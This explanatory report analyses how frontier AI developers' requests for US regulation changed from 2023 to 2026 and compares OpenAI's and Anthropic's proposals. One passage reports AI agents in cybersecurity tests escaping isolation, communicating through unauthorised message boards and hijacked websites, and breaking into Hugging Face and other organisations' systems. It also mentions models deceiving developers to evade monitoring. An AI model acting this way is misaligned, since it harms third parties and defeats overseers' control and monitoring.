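# Industry-proposed AI regulation and incentives for safety research

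## Which rules are on offer, and why might a company ask for them?

Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI have asked governments to regulate them. Their requests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The rules under discussion range from voluntary promises to outright bans, and the companies have asked for some and opposed others.

Regulation affects how much safety research companies do, because rules can require it, fund it, or make it expensive to neglect. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, including alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), evaluation, monitoring and security.

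### Developers and regulators

Few companies can build a frontier model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten in the United States and say such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all have agreements that let the federal government test their models before release.

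Legislators usually identify these companies with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The usual objection is that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers models far from the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather use criteria based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. The bill uses computation to define frontier developers, then revenue and spending to determine which of them have heavier duties.

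The US public bodies that matter here are Congress, the Commerce Department and the state governments. Congress could bind every developer in the country but has passed no frontier AI law, and Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the center was recently renamed CAISSI, adding "Super Intelligence" to its name. It has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the same article. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier safety law, but Congress could override all three, which lawyers call preemption. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and a wider range of risks and harms than any of these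 state laws.

### One model, six kinds of rule

Suppose a company has just trained a model above the threshold and wants to sell access next month, but its own tests suggest that the model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. A similar case arose in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly identify thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help.

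Under a **voluntary commitment**, a company makes a promise and faces no legal penalty for breaking it. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, and in September 2026 President Trump secured a voluntary safety pact from leading developers without saying how his administration would monitor it. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the most specific arrangement. A company may ask the government whether its model's cyber skills make it a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified benchmarks. If the model is covered, the company may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

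The company may also do none of this. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, so only the company can stop the release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a gap here, since a major developer can decline to take part. It is harder to say how free that choice is in practice. CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the detailed framework in August without publishing it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

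A **transparency law** makes developers publish safety plans and test results and report incidents, but doesn't require prior approval. The main American examples, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require a company to publish a safety framework, assess its model's risks and put safeguards in place. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar duty. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, due "before or when" the company deploys it. The company could therefore publish the report and release the model at the same time. Officials could fine it up to $1 million per violation per day for neglecting this duty, but the duty doesn't let them delay or block the release.

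Under a **mandatory outside audit** rule, the company must also let an outsider check its work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the think tank CSIS, reports that the first version of RAISE required third-party evaluation but the signed version does not. California added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois kept it in its law, SB 315.

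The FRONTIER Act would have an outside auditor check each year whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework reserves models with strong cyber skills for vetted customers and the company sells them to everyone, the auditor will report a breach. But a company can pass by following a lax framework. Because the audit is yearly, a model might also be on sale for months before the auditor checks.

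For the largest developers (above $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years), the bill adds an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It would have standing access to unredacted records and would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It could not block the release either. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

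The bill adds the Secretary's power to the audit, but a legislature could attach it to almost any of these rules. The bill limits the power tightly. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, and at a hearing the Secretary has to justify the order. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. For the cyber model, the foreseeable harm would have to be a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that only made ordinary hacking easier would probably fall outside the definition.

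**Mandatory testing before release.** The company must give the model to a government body or an approved evaluator and wait for the tests to finish. The Congressional Research Service lists this as an option for Congress. The White House considered something like it in the spring of 2026, when the economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models "after they've been proven safe", but settled for the voluntary order. The company can still release a model that does badly on the tests unless the law also sets a pass mark and forbids the release of models that fail. In that case the tester, or the agency behind it, can veto a release, which makes the rule close to a licence.

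**Licensing.** A licensing rule forbids an activity until a public authority approves it. The company applies with evidence about the model's cyber skills and its safeguards, and the authority can stop the release by refusing or by not answering. Under an emergency order, by contrast, the model stays on the market unless an official makes the case against it. A rule can also require a licence for the company or the training run, in which case the authority decides before the model exists. OpenAI publicly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023.

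**Prohibition.** Under this kind of rule, no official can grant approval. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the act's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. The model in the example may well meet that criterion. The pause could have halted the work before training finished, whether or not the model counted as superintelligent.

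### Changing costs instead of conduct

Liability and subsidy are not on the ladder because neither tells the company what to do before release. Both address externalities, the costs or benefits of an activity that fall on people other than those who decide on it.

As a made-up example, suppose further security work on the cyber model would cost the company $30 million, mostly through delay, and would cut the chance of an attack doing $1 billion of damage by five percentage points. The expected saving is $50 million, so the work is worth doing. But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is $5 million and the other $45 million is an externality, so it would lose $25 million by doing the work.

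A liability rule makes the company pay for more of the damage. At full liability, its expected saving rises to $50 million, enough to cover the cost of the safety work. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been a step toward such a rule. It required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the state's attorney general seek money from a developer whose failure to take care caused such harm. Two bills now before Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let injured parties sue over hacking by AI agents. Under any of these, the company can still release the model without a regulator's approval, though the prospect of a lawsuit might deter it.

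A subsidy instead offsets the company's cost of doing the research. In the example, any grant above $25 million, paid on condition that the company does the work, would change its decision. Executive Order 14409 includes a modest real example, directing the budget office to look for existing grant money that could go to developers of AI tools for detecting software vulnerabilities.

### Reasons to ask for a binding rule

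Most of these tools require a company to spend money or time, and some could keep a product off the market. A company might still want such a tool for several reasons, and more than one reason can apply at once.

A company may want rules that bind its rivals. If the company in the example spends a month on testing and a competitor does not, the competitor gains a month. A rule that delays both companies removes this disadvantage. Formal models of races between companies make this argument more precise. A voluntary scheme can't reliably do the same, because the rival most likely to skimp on testing is also the least likely to join.

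A company may want one federal law in place of many state laws. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These cover all kinds of AI topics, and far fewer state laws specifically target frontier models. The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel that states might also define the same AI products differently, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

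Preemption is hard to get without accepting some federal regulation in return. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip out a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president cannot override state law by executive order. If so, a company that wants preemption needs a statute, and Congress may add audits or incident reporting to it. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would leave stricter state laws in force, so a company selling nationwide would still have to meet the strictest state's rules. Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes, according to *November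 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A company may also want to avoid unpredictable government action. On June 12, 2026, ten days after the order that disclaimed any licensing, the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A statute with stated grounds, time limits and a right to appeal in court is easier to plan around. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk, though that clause might not cover an export control imposed on other grounds.

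A company might also ask for rules to gain public trust. In one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A company's claim that its cyber model is safe will persuade more people if an outsider has checked the claim and lying carries a penalty. The gain could be commercial as well as political, since hospitals and banks have to decide whether to give such a model access to their systems.

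Finally, a company may want to burden smaller competitors. Compliance has fixed costs. An audit that costs $5 million (another invented figure) would barely affect a company with $5 billion in revenue but could bankrupt one with $10 million. Schruers argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most, but a single national rule has fixed costs too. How much a rule would disadvantage smaller competitors depends largely on its thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would require the annual audit only of frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and would let the Commerce Department raise those figures but not lower them. A licence required of every developer, whatever its size, would burden newcomers much more. A plausible motive is not enough to show that any actual proposal amounts to regulatory capture,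 in which the regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

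## How have AI companies' requests to governments changed since 2023?

OpenAI's requests have changed direction twice. It asked for a licensing agency in 2023, then opposed or sought relief from milder state rules in 2024 and 2025, and by September 2026 wanted binding federal law again. Anthropic's requests have changed more steadily. It first wanted companies to face penalties mainly after a disaster, then asked for public disclosure, and now wants government to have the power to block a model.

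### 2023: a licensing agency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, two months after the company released GPT-4. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that he proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the licence. According to the law firm Pillsbury's account of the hearing, Altman preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulate people or help create new biological agents. The committee had no licensing bill before it when he made the proposal.

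Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed the idea. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), proposed two kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train or release a highly capable model. To get it, the developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test the model. The operator of the data center would need the other, which would depend on its cybersecurity and physical security. The operator might also have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Smith suggested starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities, because better algorithms would make compute a poor measure of capability. Microsoft ran GPT-4 in its own data centers, so it would have needed an operator's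 licence, but it was one of the few companies likely to qualify easily.

A Google white paper from the same month, quoted by Smith, instead recommended that governments direct existing sectoral regulators to update their rules for AI. A banking regulator would police AI in lending and a medical regulator would police AI in medicine, but no one would license the underlying model. In June 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred this arrangement to a "Department of AI".

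In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan AI framework that included licensing, but Congress never passed it. In Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Brad Smith welcomed the framework and hoped the senators would expand it to cover opportunities as well as risks.

### 2024: a state bill with penalties

The companies next had to take positions on an actual bill, California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill's text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required developers to write a safety protocol before training began and to be able to shut the model down completely. AGORA's summary, *Safe and Secure Innovation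 for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also lists annual audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours.

The July version was stricter than the final one. It would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance on safety protocols, and it would have let the state seek large penalties from a company whose protocol was inadequate, even if no one had been harmed. Unlike the system Altman had proposed, it would not have required developers to get permission to train or release a model.

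Anthropic declined to support the July version. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) agreed that companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for poor precautions before any catastrophe has happened, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and applying it to a first product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience building frontier models could easily require the wrong things.

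Anthropic proposed instead that each company design and publish its own protocol, and that the state punish companies for failing to follow it or for lying about it. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it. The state could still act early against an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic also asked that companies have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. California later adopted the 15-day deadline for most incidents in SB 53.

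An Assembly committee passed SB 1047 with significant amendments on August 15, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the penalties. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). In the letter, Anthropic still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that state officials could shape the mandatory audits. Amodei expected the potential for serious misuse of AI in as little as one to three years. He thought detailed rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in two to three years, once the industry had better-established safety practices.

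OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued in OpenAI's letter (2024) that federal agencies should handle biological and nuclear risks because they are national security matters. He added that state regulators would compete with those agencies for scarce experts and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

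Wiener was mostly right. Kwon objected to Californian officials enforcing the safety protocols, but not to the protocols themselves. The federal bills he endorsed instead would have backed the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), expanded researchers' access to computing and supported AI education. As he described them, none would have imposed a safety obligation on OpenAI.

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, as Nidumolu reported for Reuters. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, however, supported the bill on X, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

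The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, but Newsom vetoed it in September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection had little to do with either company's letter.

### 2025: relief from state law

After taking office in January 2025, the Trump administration asked for comments on a national AI Action Plan. In its March submission, OpenAI proposed that companies volunteer their models for review by the US AI Safety Institute in return for possible protection from liability and from binding state rules on frontier model security (Insurance Journal, 2025). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public policy, said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

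In its submission, Google also asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models. Anthropic focused its submission on national security, asking the government to build up its own ability to test models and to tighten export controls on chips.

Altman testified before the Senate again on May 8, 2025, alongside Microsoft's Smith. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from 2023. He told senators that the country should keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake", and he opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. The hearing's focus on competition with China explains some of the change in tone, but not why he rejected prior approval, which had been the core of his earlier proposal.

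Meanwhile, House Republicans were trying to pass a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation. Amodei opposed the ban in a *New York Times* op-ed in June, calling it too blunt for a technology changing so fast. He suggested that Congress instead require frontier developers to publish their testing policies and safety measures, and accepted that this federal standard could override state laws. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was open to preemption, but it wanted a binding federal rule in exchange, whereas OpenAI had offered voluntary cooperation. The Senate removed the ban in July.

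By then, Wiener had written a successor to SB 1047 called SB 53, a transparency bill that also protected whistleblowers. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August while the legislature was considering it. Announcing the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. In the letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California not to duplicate the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the company had said it would sign, or the testing it did with CAISI.

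The Substack writer nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, read this as a request for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a party that has met stated conditions. A company that had signed up to the European code or to CAISI testing would count as complying with California's rules. The European code is the stronger substitute because it helps companies meet obligations under a binding law, while CAISI tests models only by agreement.

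An Assembly committee soon narrowed SB 53 anyway. It deleted the audit requirement, which according to the same writer would have started only in 2030, and raised the bill's threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, a few weeks before Newsom signed it. Its reasoning resembled Amodei's in 2024, when he wrote that federal rules might be best but that Congress probably wouldn't act in time.

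### 2026: from disclosure to binding rules

New York and Illinois followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It imposes duties similar to SB 53's but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 went further by requiring independent audits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass all three laws.

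OpenAI had also started to support state laws. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (May 20, 2026) described a campaign that Lehane calls "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade states to pass matching laws that together amounted to a national standard. The company's endorsement of the mandatory audits in Illinois pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode.

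In his June essay, Amodei argued that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, but that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was the hacking skill that Mythos had shown in April. He asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block a release, based on aviation regulation.

OpenAI's position was more guarded. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, dated July 15, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to require independent audits, incident reports, strong security and whistleblower protections. He wanted states to limit themselves to published safety frameworks, incident reporting and audits. He thought anything more risked "policy creep" and that states should leave highly technical reviews of models to federal experts. Lehane also praised a new paper on international standards by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive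 of Google DeepMind.

The incidents became known over the next eight weeks. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes an attack between July 11 and 13 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its own agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity test, were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that around 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

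Anthropic announced at the end of July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed a fourth case on September 9. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, also reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks without disclosing it. The agents also used more than ten other websites to communicate without authorisation.

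On September 9 OpenAI announced its new position. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned in December. He also endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks.
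- AB 1405 makes AI auditors register and meet standards of independence.
- SB 1119 requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 makes companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company had lobbied against some of them.

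OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the four bills, since all of them had already passed the legislature. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of the announcement, according to The Business Times, or the day before, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). AB 1864 regulates gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers, not AI developers.

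Lehane's account of the past is also generous to OpenAI. He lists SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported", but Stanciuc says OpenAI first opposed it and later pushed to toughen it. Both could be accurate if OpenAI began supporting the law after it passed.

Still, the September statement went beyond the July one. In July Lehane had told states to leave technical reviews to federal experts. In September he still preferred federal assessments but backed California's system in the meantime. He also asked for two duties that his July statement did not mention. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning the pursuit of goals that violate human intent. They would also have to promptly notify any other organisation whose security a model got past during development or testing, if the model did material damage or reached confidential data. Lehane also wanted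 shared standards for when companies should slow or stop development.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

Observers have offered or implied at least five explanations for the changes in 2026: more capable models, the agents' break-ins, the government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June, the companies' planned share offerings, and the failure to win preemption. OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits in May and Anthropic asked for blocking power in June, before anyone had reported the break-ins, although coverage that treats September 9 as the turning point makes the break-ins look like the obvious cause.

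The failure to win preemption is the best explanation for OpenAI's move in May. The company had asked for federal protection from state law in March 2025, and the Senate had rejected the moratorium that July. By May 2026 California and New York had laws, and Politico described the state campaign as a "backup strategy" for an industry whose federal push was struggling. If a company can't stop states from legislating, its next best option is to get them to pass similar laws. Lehane's warning in July about a patchwork of state laws also fits this motive. But the failure to win preemption can't explain Anthropic's behaviour, because Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and was backing state laws while OpenAI was still trying to avoid them.

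More capable models explain Anthropic's change better. Amodei's 2024 letter forecast both dangerous capabilities and a case for stricter rules within about three years, and his June 2026 essay followed 22 months later, soon after Mythos. That forecast is better evidence than a reason given afterwards, but it only partly matches his later argument. In 2024 he made stricter rules depend on better-established safety practices, while in 2026 he justified them by saying the danger had arrived. Danger can arrive before anyone knows which precautions work, and Anthropic's original objection to SB 1047 was that nobody yet knew.

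Model capabilities explain much less of the change in OpenAI's requests. Its models improved greatly between GPT-4 in 2023 and the May 2025 hearing, yet Altman went from proposing government approval to opposing it. If capabilities alone drove the company's requests, it should have asked for stricter rules.

The June suspension came too late to explain OpenAI's support for audits in May, but it may have affected what the company asked for next. In his July statement, Lehane complained of "an undefined federal process" and said recent weeks had shown the need for a coherent system to get models to trusted users. He was asking for predictable procedures, which a company could want whether or not it favoured stricter safety rules.

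The break-ins matter most for explaining why Lehane's two statements differ. He published the first five days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, and the second seven weeks after. In September he asked for a duty to notify any organisation whose security a model has bypassed, which closely fits that attack, and for monitoring, which addresses the same problem. He didn't mention any of the incidents, but what he asked for is stronger evidence of their influence than the reason he gave.

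OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, a week before the second statement, so the dates alone don't distinguish the effect of the break-ins from that of the new model. Astra and OpenAI's evidence that AI was speeding up its research fit the passages on recursive self-improvement better than the break-ins do. Neither explanation is needed for the request for binding federal audits, which Lehane had already made in July.

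The planned share offerings are the hardest explanation to test. The Business Times reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. A company about to sell shares might want settled rules and a reputation for caution, but it might equally want to avoid new costs and any official who could block its main product. The direction of the companies' requests therefore cannot confirm that the offerings influenced them, and neither can the dates, because preparing an offering takes many months.

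Political conditions also changed, and those changes fit OpenAI's two reversals better than changes in AI capabilities do. Altman proposed licensing to receptive senators, then opposed prior approval under an administration that had signalled a hands-off approach. By September 2026, three states had enacted frontier laws and members of Congress were drafting a federal one. A company that expects to be regulated anyway can gain more by helping to write the rules than by opposing them.

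## What do the companies' proposals of 2026 say?

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026, eight days apart. Both plans would have outsiders test frontier models for catastrophic risks. The main difference is that OpenAI would let the developer decide whether to release a model that does badly, while Anthropic wanted some way for the government to block it. Anthropic narrowed that power considerably in a draft bill that leaked in October. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a much broader one.

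### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, proposes that Congress turn the duties that state laws in California, New York and Illinois already impose into a national standard, and give CAISI a larger role. Developers would evaluate their models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for loss of control and misalignment, and for progress toward recursive self-improvement. They would publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers, and guard unreleased models' weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy). Large developers would also hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own frameworks.

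OpenAI's June proposal would require developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those "involving deployed models". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test, so the duty might not have covered the attack. In September, OpenAI asked for a duty to notify victims of breaches that occur during development and testing, which would fill a gap in its June proposal.

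The main new element is a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would first get a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers, and the requirement would start once it had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. The law would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

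Suppose CAISI finds that the cyber model from the earlier example can break into hospital networks and that users can easily get around its safeguards. The company could publish this finding, explain why it disagrees, and release the model the same day. If CAISI were busy with a competitor's model, the deadline might pass with no finding to publish.

In a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that this makes the evaluation closer to advice than to a gate. Companies would face only the embarrassment of a bad finding and a possible lawsuit after something goes wrong. Khan thinks that is workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. The deadline makes the problem worse, because the rule would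 constrain companies least when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension when it runs late.

OpenAI's design has some merit, because a new agency with no track record could hold up a model for bad reasons, including political ones. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor away from releases is a legitimate aim, but her extension would also prevent indefinite delay, without making release automatic. She estimates that the House draft bill of June implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. She expects the harder problem to be paying experts enough to keep them from working for the companies.

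OpenAI also proposed periodic assessments by private organisations that CAISI has certified. These would cover models that a company uses only internally and its progress toward recursive self-improvement, which a pre-release test could miss. The results would go to CAISI to inform policymakers, but would not give anyone the power to halt development or deployment. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that hadn't gone through a recognised evaluation. A developer that skipped testing could therefore lose government customers, but one that did badly would not automatically lose them.

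On liability, OpenAI asked for "enforceable consequences" without naming any amounts, and opposed blanket safe harbours for severe harms. In March 2025, it had sought possible protection from liability in return for voluntary testing. Khan points out that the blueprint leaves the hard questions open, such as what standard of care applies, who may sue, and whether following the framework would count in a company's defence. OpenAI's position on preemption changed less. It proposed that Congress override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework was in place, but leave states free to legislate on matters such as youth protection and electricity.

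### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) was more specific about which developers its Advanced AI Framework would cover. It would cover those that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (R&D). The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but the financial test exempts smaller companies. A company with $400 million in annual AI revenue and $900 million in annual AI R&D spending would be exempt however dangerous its models were. Anthropic wanted an agency to review the criteria every year and suggested that a test based on capabilities might eventually make more sense.

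The duties focus on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Developers would publish a safety framework, a system card (a report on a model's abilities and test results) for each major release, and a risk report at least every six months. The risk report would cover any internal model substantially riskier than the ones on sale, so a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by not releasing its most dangerous model. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the deadline Anthropic had asked California for in 2024. Reportable incidents would include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

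Under Anthropic's proposal, each developer would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's best models, and state in a published review whether it agrees with the company's estimate of the risk. This goes further than the annual audit in OpenAI's blueprint, in which the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The independent evaluator could conclude that a model is dangerous even if the company followed its framework perfectly.

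The framework is less definite about blocking models than the essay Amodei published with it, which called for unsafe releases to be "blocked or reversed". In the framework, Anthropic wanted a way to "block or deter" dangerous models, and offered legislators a menu. An agency could act on any of four findings:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
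- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency might then fine the company, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to limit the agency. Legislators could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, or stop it from acting on its own view of the risk.

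Legislators could therefore write very different laws from the same framework. Under a strong law, the agency would halt a model by its own order and the company would appeal afterwards, while under a weak one the agency would sue for a fine. The limit on the agency's own judgement also matters, because if officials may act only on a danger that the company or its evaluator has reported, a lenient evaluator can remove the most important ground for blocking a model.

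Anthropic proposed that Congress not preempt state law "unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime that meets or exceeds ..." in the company's framework. Even then, Congress should override state law only for the specific functions that the federal regime has taken over, and courts should resolve ambiguity in the states' favour. Complying with federal rules would give a company no immunity under state law. Penalties for skipping evaluations or reports would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

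### From framework to draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson described it as putting the June framework into practice, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill keeps much of that framework. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would still have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and submit to regular outside evaluation.

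The government's power to block models shrank the most. Under the draft, it could stop a model's release or use only if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. A catastrophe would mean over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. The draft would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model.

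The harm figures come from California law, whose definition of catastrophic risk Anthropic had already recommended in June. The bigger change was the word "imminent". The framework would have let an agency act on a "significant risk", and a risk can be significant long before it is imminent. For example, tests might show that a model could guide an amateur through most of the work of making a pathogen. The danger would be obvious, but Commerce might struggle to call it imminent, because the attack might be a year away and nobody could say who would carry it out.

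The draft drops two other grounds for blocking. One is procedural failure, such as giving an evaluator too little access. The other is automated research, which is not among the three sources of danger that justify an order. However, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft has other provisions for it.

Going to court was one option among several in June and became the only route in October. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin noticed that the draft has no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk could itself justify action, whereas under the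 draft Commerce would have to make its own detailed case.

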